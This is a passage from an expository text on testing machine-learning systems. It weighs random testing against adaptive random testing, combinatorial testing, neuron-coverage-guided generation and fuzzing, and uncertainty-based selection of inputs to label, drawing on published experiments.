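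Learned systems also rarely fail on every input in a class. The animal app gets perhaps 20% of night photographs wrong, so a test with one night photograph will probably pass. In the model, designed tests have an advantage because they never try the same class twice. Much of that advantage disappears here, because a second random test in the same class can find a defect that the first one missed.

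The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose the k classes are equally large and the bad ones fail on a share r of their inputs. A designer who tests every class m times spends m·k·c units of time and misses a given bad class with probability (1 − r)^m. In the same time, random testing misses it with probability of about e^(−r·m·c). These are equal when

c = −ln(1 − r)/r.

For r = 20%, c is about 1.12, so a designed test can cost only about 12% more than a random one, however many rounds the designer completes. If the bad class is a tenth of the average size, the limit rises to about 11 times the cost of a random test. For learned systems, then, expensive test design is mostly worthwhile when it leads the tester to small classes that random inputs seldom reach, or to classes the tester has some reason to suspect.

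### When one test takes an hour

The cost c is a ratio, so it depends as much on the price of running a test as on the price of designing one:

c = 1 + (time spent on design) / (time to run and check a random test).

Suppose a computer needs a minute to choose each test. For a program that runs in a hundredth of a second, c is about 6,000, and random testing will almost certainly win. For a driving simulation that takes an hour, c is about 1.02. It is also close to 1 when a person has to spend a long time judging each answer. Many learned systems are slow to test for one of these reasons, so results about small, fast programs may not apply to them.

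When c is low, a small improvement in finding failures is enough to pay for the design, but a low c doesn't make that improvement any more likely. Design can also be expensive. The night photographs for the animal app cost four times as much as random uploads, so their c was 4.

### Adaptive random testing

Researchers have argued over the cost of design most directly in the case of adaptive random testing, which tries to spread tests evenly over the inputs. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, described a version that works as follows:

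1. Run one random test.
2. If it passes, draw ten new random candidates.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest and discard the other nine.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a test fails.

Suppose a program takes two numbers between 0 and 10, and the tests (2, 2) and (8, 3) have passed. A candidate at (3, 3) is 1.4 away from its nearest earlier test, while one at (7, 8) is 5.1 away. If these were the only two candidates, the tester would run (7, 8).

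Adaptive random testing relies on failing inputs being close together. If a programmer writes x + y > 3 instead of x + y > 4, the program fails in a diagonal strip, and an input right next to a passing one will probably pass too. Other mistakes make a program fail throughout a block of inputs. But *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) also gives an example of a program that fails only when both inputs are multiples of four. Its failures are scattered over the whole range, so spreading the tests out gains little. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites several earlier studies in which strips and blocks were more common than scattered points.

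The 2004 experiment used 12 small numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, which made them fail on between 0.03% and 0.18% of inputs. On average, adaptive random testing reached the first failure with 34% to 52% fewer tests for nine programs, 11% fewer for another, and less than 2% fewer for the last two, a difference small enough to be chance. The best result slightly exceeds the 50% limit for a tester who doesn't know where the failures are. This is possible on a particular program because the limit is an average over all the places the failures could be.

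These figures don't include the time spent choosing tests. With ten candidates for each test, a run of n tests takes about 5n² distance calculations. For the program airy, the average number of tests fell from 1,381 to 799. A run of 799 tests takes about 3.2 million distance calculations, or about 5,500 for each test saved. If those 5,500 calculations take longer than running one test, the method wastes time. The number of calculations per test saved grows as failures get rarer. For a program that fails once in a million inputs, even halving the number of tests would take about 2.5 million distance calculations per test saved.

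In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) raised this objection after a much larger experiment, with 3,727 programs containing inserted faults and nearly ten trillion tests. They criticized earlier studies for relying on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates. On a well-known program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even for a small, fixed number of tests, where computing the distances between tests takes less time, adaptive random testing did only slightly better than random testing. They concluded that the computing time probably rules the method out in most situations.

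In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) replied on behalf of a group whose version of the method had been criticised. That version needed fewer tests to find a first fault but took 1.6 times as long on average, and Meyer pointed out that the group had reported this openly. He accepted the main argument, writing that "what counts is total time", and warned that clever ideas can take so long to set up that they lose any benefit. But he rejected conclusions drawn from inserted faults, which in his experience resemble typing errors more than mistakes in a programmer's reasoning. That objection would apply equally to the 2004 experiment, which also used inserted faults.

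Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed to find the distances. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023), for example, uses an approximate search for the nearest earlier test. But for a system that is slow to test, the objection largely does not apply, even without such improvements.

Yoon and colleagues tested this kind of system using 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions to a language model with gaps for the user's text. They chose the order in which to try the available inputs. Under one of their distance measures, two texts are close if compressing them together produces a file not much bigger than compressing one alone. Choosing 500 inputs out of 1,000 this way took 67 seconds, or 0.13 seconds each. If a person needed 30 seconds to judge each answer, c would be about 1.004. A rival method that measures the diversity of the whole set took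 1,648 seconds, which would raise c to only 1.11.

The gains were modest. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how early the failures turn up, a random order scores about 50. The compression distance raised the average score by 7%, to between 53 and 54. On a task about following directions, the score rose from 48 to 83, but on 17 of the 46 tasks it was lower than for a random order. Two other distances, one based on pairs of neighbouring items in the text and one on its meaning, gave no statistically significant improvement overall. Spreading tests out takes almost no extra work, but it can make failures turn up later if the distance has little to do with why the system fails.

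Yoon and colleagues also adapted the method to learned systems. The original version stops at the first failure so that a programmer can fix the fault. They let the search continue and measured distances only from inputs that had passed, so that new tests could land near earlier failures. This raised the score on 32 of the 46 tasks, though by less than 1% on average. They argue that several similar failures help a developer see a pattern. In one task, for instance, the model mistook company descriptions for building descriptions when the text mentioned locations.

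### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing suits systems with many settings, such as the weather, time of day and traffic in a driving simulator. The tester chooses a small set of tests in which every pair of values, or every triple, occurs at least once, instead of trying every combination. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. Any set of tests that covers all pairs will include this combination.

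The method works if failures depend on only a few settings at once. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that in the institute's studies between 1999 and 2004, most failures depended on one or two settings and nearly all on six or fewer. Those studies predate modern neural networks, whose failures may depend on more settings at once.

Five settings with four values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests cover every pair. A random test includes a given pair of values with probability 1/16, so 16 random tests include it with probability

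1 − (15/16)^16 ≈ 64%.

Random testing would need 47 tests to cover an average of 95% of the combinations of any two settings. The designed set loses nearly all its advantage on failures it was not built to find. For example, its 16 tests cover 25% of the 64 combinations of any three settings, while 16 random tests cover 22% on average.

Random testing becomes nearly as effective as designed testing as the number of settings grows. In a set of tests that covers all pairs, each setting needs a different sequence of values across the tests, because two settings with the same sequence would never take unequal values. Short sequences are limited in number, so more settings eventually require more tests. When a system has enough four-valued settings that the designed set needs 47 tests, 47 random tests include any given pair with 95% probability. Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of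 the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, proved that the two methods become equally effective in the limit. Since computing a designed set for hundreds or thousands of settings is slow, they think random testing may do better for some large systems. They add that random testing guarantees some minimum chance of finding a failure even if the tester lacks the resources for the full designed set.

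All this assumes the settings are independent. Arcuri and Briand found that random testing can do arbitrarily worse when some combinations are impossible. Suppose a simulator has ten on/off switches and a towing mode that works only when all ten are on. Of the 1,025 possible combinations, only one includes towing. A test set that covers all pairs of settings has to include it, but 16 random tests have only a 1.6% chance of doing so.

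## Image classifiers and tests that aim to activate more neurons

A tester can combine a driving simulator's settings in pairs, but an image classifier's input is only pixels, and covering every pair of pixel values would mostly produce images that look like static. In 2017, researchers instead proposed choosing test images that activate more of the classifier's neurons.

Tests that aim to activate more neurons are modeled on code coverage in ordinary software testing, which is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Programmers measure it because a test can't expose a mistake in a line that never runs. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that code coverage doesn't work for neural networks. Ten randomly picked inputs ran 100% of the code of every network they tried, because the code does the same arithmetic whatever the picture shows. They therefore counted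 neurons instead of lines. Neurons are the small computing units that make up a network. Each one combines the outputs of earlier neurons into a number, and a high number may mean that the neuron has detected something, such as an edge, a nose or a wheel.

### Five neurons and three photographs

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates:

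neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds the threshold on some test) / (all neurons)

Suppose the animal app has only five neurons, and a tester runs three photographs through it. The app labels the parrot and the fox by day correctly, but it labels the fox at night as a dog.

| Neuron | Fox by day | Fox at night | Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
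| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the fox by day activates neurons 1 and 2, so coverage is 40%. The fox at night activates the same two neurons, so coverage stays at 40%. The parrot activates neurons 3 and 4, which brings coverage to 80%.

A finer variant, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training images into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If every range runs from 0 to 1 and k is 4, the five neurons have 20 sections. The fox by day reaches five of them (25%), the fox at night adds two (bringing the total to 35%), and the parrot adds five more (60%). The fox at night is the only failure, but it adds the least to both neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage. Another variant, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs that fall outside the training range.

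The same test images can look thorough or inadequate depending on the threshold a neuron's output must exceed to count as activated. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) cite a finding that 25 random images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, activate nearly all of a classifier's neurons if the threshold is zero. When Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75, the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in the three networks they tested.

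### How DeepXplore makes networks disagree

DeepXplore starts from an existing image, called a seed, and alters it as follows:

1. Take several networks that do the same task, and a seed that they all put in the same class, such as "car".
2. Pick one of the networks at random.
3. Work out which small changes to the pixels would make this network less confident in "car" while the others stay confident.
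4. Pick a neuron that no test has activated yet, and favour changes that also raise its output.
5. Change the pixels slightly in the best direction, within limits meant to keep the image realistic.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the networks disagree.

The limits allow changes such as different lighting, one black rectangle that hides part of the picture, or several tiny ones that look like dirt on a lens. The quantity that the method tries to increase is

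Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁·Fⱼ(x) + λ₂·f(x),

where Fⱼ(x) is the chosen network's confidence in the original class for image x, the sum adds up the confidence of the other networks, and f(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the second and third terms. A tester can compute the best direction quickly because a network's output changes smoothly with its input, which is rarely true of ordinary programs.

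Disagreement between the networks serves as the oracle. If two of them classify an image as a car and the third classifies it as a face, at least one must be wrong. This saves a great deal of human work because nobody has to label the image, but if every network classifies a coral snake as a milk snake, the test passes despite the error.

Pei and colleagues tried the method on 15 networks, three for each of five datasets of ordinary pictures, driving scenes and malware. From 2,000 seeds, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. For the three ImageNet classifiers, more than 98% of the seeds led to a disagreement. A 2019 version of *DeepXplore* reports an average time of under a second per failing input on an ordinary laptop. Disagreements are therefore easy to produce on purpose, but these counts don't measure how often a user would encounter one.

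DeepXplore compared its method with random testing by the number of neurons each activated. Its images activated 34.4% more on average than the same number of images picked at random from the test set. This is weak evidence that the method is good at finding defects, because it was designed to activate neurons.

A better comparison is between DeepXplore with and without the coverage term, which Pei and colleagues ran three times on 2,000 MNIST seeds each. Aiming for coverage reduced the number of disagreements every time:

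| Run | Disagreements without the coverage term | Disagreements with it | Neuron coverage without it | Neuron coverage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

They argue that the smaller sets are more useful because they are more diverse, and that anyone can inflate a raw count by making tiny changes to one failing image. The second point is right, and is why distinct kinds of failure should be counted. But they measured diversity as the average distance between an altered image and its own seed. That distance rose by 7% to 30%, so the coverage term led to heavier alterations. A thousand digits with the same heavy smudge would score well on this measure but might all expose the same defect.

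Retraining three digit classifiers with 100 extra images from DeepXplore improved accuracy by 1% to 3% more than retraining them with 100 random images. The networks probably already classified most of the random digits correctly, so those images added little to their training.

### Fuzzing, or altering images and keeping the new ones

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by making large numbers of random changes to valid inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzers, which have found many serious bugs in ordinary programs, keep the altered inputs that reach new code and change them again. In 2018 two groups adapted this loop to neural networks:

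1. Choose an image from a pool of seeds.
2. Alter it at random, for example by adding noise or rotating it.
3. Run the network on the result.
4. If the network fails, record the failure.
5. If the altered image adds coverage, put it in the pool. Otherwise, discard it.

The loop can therefore accumulate many small changes, but only if each one adds coverage. TensorFuzz treats the outputs of a whole layer as one pattern instead of counting single neurons. An image adds coverage if its pattern is far enough from every earlier one.

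Odena and Goodfellow compared their fuzzer with random search on a digit classifier. They trained the classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula that could produce a numerical error, although none of the MNIST images triggered it. The fuzzer found an error in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. If those million samples were independent, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that this kind of random search would trigger the error less than about three times in a million samples.

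In a second trial, they reduced the precision of a classifier's numbers from 32 to 16 bits, as developers do to run a network on a phone. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then altered images within a fixed limit and found a disagreement for 70% of the images it started from. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of alterations. In a third trial, the fuzzer and random search each spent 24 hours on a small language model. Both got the model to repeat words, but the fuzzer got it to produce six of ten forbidden words and random search only one.

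These are among the best results for coverage guidance, and they fit the theory of hidden classes, since random inputs almost never triggered the errors. But Odena and Goodfellow describe their random search only briefly. If it altered each image once and started again, some of the fuzzer's advantage may come from making repeated changes to the same image. Comparing the fuzzer with a random search that also kept its altered images would show how much of the advantage comes from coverage guidance.

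Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, ran a similar loop for 24 hours on each of seven networks, with six measures of coverage in turn. Coverage is the average over the networks, and the failures are totals:

| What the fuzzer tried to cover | Coverage at the start | Coverage at the end | Failing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated neurons | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| Sections of each neuron's training range | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
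| Outputs above or below the training range | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Outputs above the training range | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Neurons that are among the most active in their layer | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Neurons that are among the least active in their layer | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

The fuzzer found the most failures with a coverage measure that rose by only four percentage points. It found the second-fewest with a measure that rose by 47 points, perhaps partly because that measure is slow to compute and left time for fewer tests. The table compares coverage measures only with each other, not with a fuzzer that ignores coverage.

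One result suggests that coverage guidance can hinder the search for failures. On the ResNet-20 network, the fuzzer designed to activate neurons found no failures. After 24 batches of images, it could no longer raise coverage, so it stopped adding to its pool. Every later test was one small change away from an image already in the pool, and Xie and colleagues explain that one such change seldom caused a mistake.

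### Coverage with the number of tests held fixed

Early support for neuron coverage often came from experiments in which researchers added adversarial images (images altered to fool the network) to a set of ordinary ones and saw coverage rise. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that adding any images might have done the same. In their trial, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images covered 58.5% of a classifier's neuron sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

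They then kept the number of tests constant. For nine combinations of dataset and network, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs each, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. If coverage is a good guide, the sets with more adversarial inputs should have higher coverage. With up to four ways of making the adversarial inputs, this gave 29 cases:

| Correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs | Sections of the training range | Outputs above the training range |
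|---|---|---|
| Moderate or stronger, positive | 1 | 5 |
| Weak, positive | 6 | 9 |
| Not significant | 9 | 12 |
| Negative | 13 | 3 |

The second column shows the best of the five measures based on neurons. Chen and colleagues reached the same general conclusion when they looked at the share of inputs on which the network failed.

A measure called surprise coverage did better. It compares the network's internal response to each test with its responses to the training data, and gives a higher score to test sets that include more degrees of unfamiliarity. The better of its two versions had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine combinations, including about 0.91 on MNIST and up to 0.99 on driving scenes. This is some evidence that variety in the inputs matters more than the number of neurons they activate. But the correlation was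 close to zero for one of the two ImageNet classifiers and weak at best for the other. The results also depended on an upper limit that the tester has to choose. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit, one correlation on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.71 to −0.86.

Other critics studied how coverage affects test generation or retraining. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raises a similar doubt. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), describes several more such studies. Li and colleagues (2019) argued that coverage measures based on a network's structure could be misleading. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) started with an attack that fools classifiers by following their gradients, the directions in which small pixel changes do most harm. Adding the goal of raising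 neuron coverage made the attack worse at fooling the network. Yan and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on images from DeepHunter and found that the networks did not improve steadily as the coverage of the images rose.

Yang and colleagues repeated the work of Yan's group with larger networks and an extra dataset of satellite images. They also came close to testing coverage itself. They altered training images at random, kept those that the network got wrong, and divided them into images that added coverage and images that didn't. If coverage is useful, retraining on the images that added it should produce better networks. They found no significant difference on any of 11 measures of quality. The p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least as large if the two groups were equally useful, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. A small benefit is still possible, since a test with few networks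 could easily miss it.

They also confirmed that gradient attacks cause more failures than DeepHunter does. This is evidence against coverage guidance, but it doesn't support random testing, because gradient attacks are also designed tests and they use much more information about the network.

The same study also found that retraining on images from gradient attacks did not fix the failures that DeepHunter found, and tended to make the network worse on them. This remained true when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast and individual pixels, which are closer to the changes that gradient attacks make. The two methods therefore seem to find different defects, and a developer may want both. But DeepHunter alters images at random, so random alterations without coverage guidance might have found the same defects.

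Research on coverage continued despite the criticism. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and still listed the link between neuron coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

### Why more coverage need not mean more defects

An example from the 2019 version of *DeepXplore* shows the main difficulty. A network that sorts pictures into faces and cars has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car, and random testing will probably miss this error because few pictures contain red noses. Neuron coverage would also miss it. A photograph of an ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a photograph of a red car activates the red neuron, so both neurons count as covered even if no test includes a clown.

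Failures of this kind depend on combinations of neurons, and there are far too many combinations to test. Even the animal app's five neurons can form 32 patterns of active and inactive, and three photographs can test at most three of them. A small digit classifier with 268 neurons has more patterns than there are atoms in the visible universe. TensorFuzz does compare whole patterns, which may be one reason for its better results.

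The analogy with code also fails because a neuron has no mistake of its own to expose. If a line of code divides by the wrong number, running it will often reveal the mistake. But neurons are active in normal operation, and the same neurons may contribute to both right and wrong answers, as they did for the two foxes. Chen and colleagues explain their results similarly, noting that adversarial inputs are widely spread over the same regions as ordinary ones.

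Neuron coverage seems to measure the variety of subjects in the pictures. Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit activated 74 of the same neurons on average, out of about 84 each, while images of different digits had 46 in common. A tester could get the same kind of variety by including every digit. As with partition testing, covering everything evenly helps only if the failures are concentrated in parts that random inputs seldom reach, and the network won't necessarily fail when an inactive neuron becomes active.

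### Altered images that no longer match their labels

Random photographs from real use are valid inputs by definition, but altered photographs may not be. A fuzzer that repeatedly alters its own output can produce images that nobody could recognize. It also keeps the seed image's label for every altered version, so if it rotates a 6 until it looks like a 9, the classifier's answer of "9" counts as a failure.

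A few invalid images can badly distort the results, because classifiers disagree with the assumed label on nearly all of them. Suppose that 16% of the altered images are invalid, the same share that failed Riccio and Tonella's automated checks. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the assumed label on 90% of those and misclassifies 5% of the valid ones. In 1,000 tests, the tester would count 144 false failures and 42 real ones. The apparent failure rate would be 18.6% instead of 5%, and more than three quarters of the counted failures would be false.

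Invalid images can also change which method appears to be better. If one method reports 100 failures, of which 95 are valid, and a second reports 300, of which 60 are valid, the second seems three times as good but has found fewer valid failures. Coverage guidance may favour the second method. Chen and colleagues found that one common way of making adversarial images was more likely to produce images far from the ordinary ones, including some unrelated to the task, and that such images easily push neurons outside their training range. A fuzzer that aims for boundary coverage would keep these images.

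Xie and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting the changes. DeepHunter may shift, scale, shear or rotate an image only once. It may change a small number of pixels by any amount, or a larger number by a limited amount. But these limits don't closely match what people see. A few dark pixels can turn a 3 into an 8, while fog changes almost every pixel of a street scene, but a driver would still recognise it.

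### FuzzInsight and the missing comparison

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared fuzzing methods on a much larger scale. They tested every combination of seven coverage measures, three ways of choosing seeds and four image datasets, and ran each of the 84 setups for 15,000 rounds. The datasets contained handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs and the 100 classes of small pictures in CIFAR-100. They dropped DeepHunter's pixel limits so they could use fog, rain and blur.

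The choice of coverage measure made little difference. A fuzzer that aimed to raise one measure usually raised the others about as much, and retraining on the failing images improved the networks by similar amounts whichever measure the fuzzer used. On average, retraining raised accuracy on failing images that the networks had not trained on from 2.8% to 80.4%. The starting accuracy was so low because the fuzzer had selected images that the networks misclassified. The gain shows that the networks learned to handle these kinds of fog and blur, but it is much weaker evidence of their accuracy in real use.

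Run times differed far more. The fastest measure, which uses only the network's final layer to record how far each image lies from the centre of its class, took about 128 minutes per dataset on average. The average for k-multisection coverage was more than 52 hours, 24.6 times as long. On CIFAR-100, the times were 126 and 9,354 minutes, a 74-fold difference.

The way of choosing seeds mattered too. Vekariya and colleagues counted the share of the original images that led to at least one failure:

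| Way of choosing the next image | Share of seeds that led to a failure |
|---|---|
| TensorFuzz: one of the five newest images or one random image | 7.0% |
| DeepHunter: images already altered often become less likely | 64.6% |
| Equalized Sampling: no seed may have more than 100 turns | 77.6% |

Using more seeds (starting images) generally produced better training images. On CIFAR-100, Equalized Sampling improved accuracy on unseen failing images by 84 percentage points, nearly 7 points more than DeepHunter's strategy and 60 more than TensorFuzz's. Retraining on the images from TensorFuzz's strategy lowered accuracy on the original test images by 21 points on average. On house numbers, DeepHunter's strategy did slightly better than Equalized Sampling. These results are the clearest evidence in favour of varied inputs, and the variety came from the starting images.

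Random selection provides much of that variety without any special rule. If each of the 15,000 rounds had drawn one seed image at random, the draws would have covered about 70% of the seeds on average over the four datasets. Not all of those seeds would have led to a failure, so the figure is not directly comparable with the table, but it suggests that TensorFuzz's strategy of favoring recent images did much worse than random selection would have.

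FuzzInsight did not include a setup without coverage guidance, so the similar results could mean either that all seven measures guide the search equally well or that none of them adds much to random alteration. Yang and colleagues found that failures without new coverage were about as useful for retraining as failures with it, which makes the second explanation more plausible, but only a direct comparison could settle the question. A fair comparison would use the same seeds, alterations and validity checks, and replace the coverage check with a random choice that keeps the same share of images.

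It would also have to give both methods the same amount of time. An unguided fuzzer computes no coverage, so it should be at least as fast as the fastest of the seven. On CIFAR-100, it could then run at least 74 tests in the time k-multisection coverage needs for one.

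## Choosing which pictures to label

Users of the animal app upload new photographs all the time, so its developers can get test inputs without altering existing ones. But someone has to label the new photographs, and labeling is often the most expensive part of testing a classifier. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labeling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years.

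Suppose the developers have 100,000 recent uploads and can label only 500. The app's three defect classes cause about 1,100 failures among the 100,000, so a random 500 would contain five or six. The share of the sample that fails is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but its standard error (the typical distance from the truth) is 0.47 percentage points, which is large for a rate of 1.1%. Five or six failures also give the developers few examples to work from. If they instead pick the 500 photographs that look most likely to fail, they may find hundreds of failures, but they lose the unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

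### Uncertainty and diversity

A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one for each class, which add up to 1. Feng and colleagues reasoned that a network is more likely to be wrong when it spreads the probability over several classes. Their DeepGini score measures the spread as

1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Here are the scores of two photographs of foxes:

| Photograph | Fox | Dog | Wolf | DeepGini score |
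|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0016 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.10 |
| At night | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1 − (0.1600 + 0.2025 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.62 |

The tester runs the app on all 100,000 photographs, sorts them by score and labels the top 500. The night photograph, which the app classifies as a dog, would rank far above the daylight one.

Other uncertainty scores use the highest probability (the model's confidence), the gap between the two highest, or the entropy of the whole list. With two classes, all of them rank the images in the same order. With more classes the rankings can differ, but there is little evidence that a more elaborate formula helps. Weiss and Tonella make the same point in the title of their replication study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022).

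In selection by diversity, the tester chooses images that differ from one another, so as not to label 500 versions of one failure. Adaptive random testing spreads tests out for a similar reason. *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022) describes ATS, which measures how much the model's outputs differ between images. Another method, geometric diversity, compares visual features that a separate network extracts.

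### More failures, but not always more kinds

The early evidence for these methods lacks the most important comparison here, which is with random selection. DeepGini and ATS both did better than selection by neuron coverage, but that is a weak baseline and may do worse than random selection.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, included random selection among 15 methods. They used 22 classification settings, with handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps that might be malware, and between 50 and 200 labels. They also grouped similar failures into clusters and counted each cluster as one kind of failure. In a further trial on film reviews, they used 500 to 1,000 labels. These are the average results:

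| Selection method | Failures, 22 settings | Kinds, 22 settings | Failures, larger trial | Kinds, larger trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.6 | 2.7 | 109 | 2.8 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.7 | 114 | 2.5 |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 2.2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 6.9 | 356 | 2.3 |
| Distance-based surprise | 105.1 | 10.2 | 610 | 2.7 |

Distance-based surprise is one of the scores used to compute surprise coverage. It is high when the nearest training example of the predicted class is far away and an example of another class is close, with distance measured between the network's internal responses. Computing it took about 0.4 seconds per selected input, which is negligible compared with the time a person needs to label one.

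DeepGini found nearly four times as many failures as random selection, and distance-based surprise found nearly seven times as many. The advantage in kinds of failure was smaller, and it disappeared in the larger trial on film reviews, where DeepGini found more than three times as many failures as random selection but slightly fewer kinds. Most of the extra failures were therefore probably repeats. A method that picks uncertain inputs from familiar data and random inputs from unfamiliar data found only 193 failures, but they fell into 16.7 clusters.

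The clusters seem to resemble defect classes. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a network on most of one cluster, accuracy on the rest of it rose by 67 to 87 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but by only 16 to 32 points on other clusters. But counting clusters is somewhat unfair to random selection. In one setting, random selection found 2.75 failures on average but no clusters, so a lone failure apparently doesn't count as a cluster, even if it is the first sign of a new defect.

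The inputs that revealed the most failures were not the best training data either. Retraining on the inputs with the highest surprise lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while retraining on those chosen for geometric diversity raised it by 4.31 points. Neuron coverage had one success, on networks that predict steering angles, where it found 66 failures on average, compared with 38 for random selection.

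A score that works on one task can do worse than random selection on another. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested 17 models that classify program code, using 200 labels each time. One of their methods is more likely to select inputs with higher scores. With distance-based surprise as the score, it found 97 failures on recognising duplicate code, compared with 41 for random selection. On a task about security flaws, it found 68, compared with 77 for random selection. When the score was instead the gap between the two highest probabilities, the method found 94 failures on the security task.

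Random selection is also harder to beat when a model fails often. A perfect selector could find 100 times as many failures as a random sample if the model gets 1% of inputs wrong, but at most 2.5 times as many if it gets 40% wrong, as several of these code models did.

### Failures the model is confident about

Uncertainty scores rank a failure low if the model is confident in its wrong answer. Suppose the app gives a photograph of a coral snake a probability of 0.98 for milk snake and 0.01 each for coral snake and one other class. The DeepGini score is

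1 − (0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.04.

The snake's score is lower than the score of the daylight fox, which the app gets right. A tester who labels pictures from the highest score down will run out of money long before reaching the snake.

Confident failures can easily form a defect class. If every snake with red bands in the training data was a milk snake, the app can mislabel a coral snake with high confidence, and it will probably make the same mistake with the next one. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, mention biased training data and overfitting as possible causes of confident failures. They did not group the failures by cause, so it is unclear how often confident failures form a class.

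The experiments show that high-confidence failures matter. One digit classifier failed on 95 of 10,000 images. With 200 labels, a method guided by confidence found about 45 of these failures in almost every run, but the number found levelled off as more labels were added. Most of the remaining failures had high confidence, and the method seldom selected such images. With 400 or 800 labels, distance-based surprise found more failures than the confidence method. On CIFAR-100, failures were common even at high confidence.

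Researchers have therefore looked for scores that don't depend only on uncertainty. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (September 2026) combines uncertainty with how unusual an input is. But this may not help with the snake either. Guerriero and colleagues point out that distance is unreliable when an image closely resembles training images that have a different label, as a coral snake resembles milk snakes. A tester who suspects the problem can look for snakes on purpose. Otherwise, the safest course is to choose some photographs at random, since that doesn't depend on any score being right.

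### Using one sample for both purposes

A tester can look for failures and still estimate the failure rate, as long as chance decides which images to label and the tester knows the probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing image x in ordinary random sampling, and q(x) the probability the tester actually uses. Each failure then gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimate from n labels is

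(1/n) · Σ zᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where zᵢ is 1 if image i fails and 0 if it doesn't. An image that is ten times as likely to enter the sample as it should be counts for a tenth as much. On average the two effects cancel, because q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x). Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose the app is uncertain about 5,000 of the 100,000 photographs, including all 1,000 on which it fails at night. The other 101 failures, with fences and coral snakes, are confident ones. For each label, the tester tosses a coin to decide which group to draw from:

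| | Uncertain photographs | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Number of photographs | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Failures among them | 1,000 | 101 |
| Expected labels | 250 | 250 |
| Expected failures found | 50 | 0.27 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The tester expects to find about 50 failures instead of five or six. About 10% of the sample fails, but the weighted estimate averages (50 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 1.9)/500, or 1.1%, which is the true failure rate. The standard error falls from 0.47 to 0.24 percentage points, and ordinary random sampling would need about 1,950 labels to match that.

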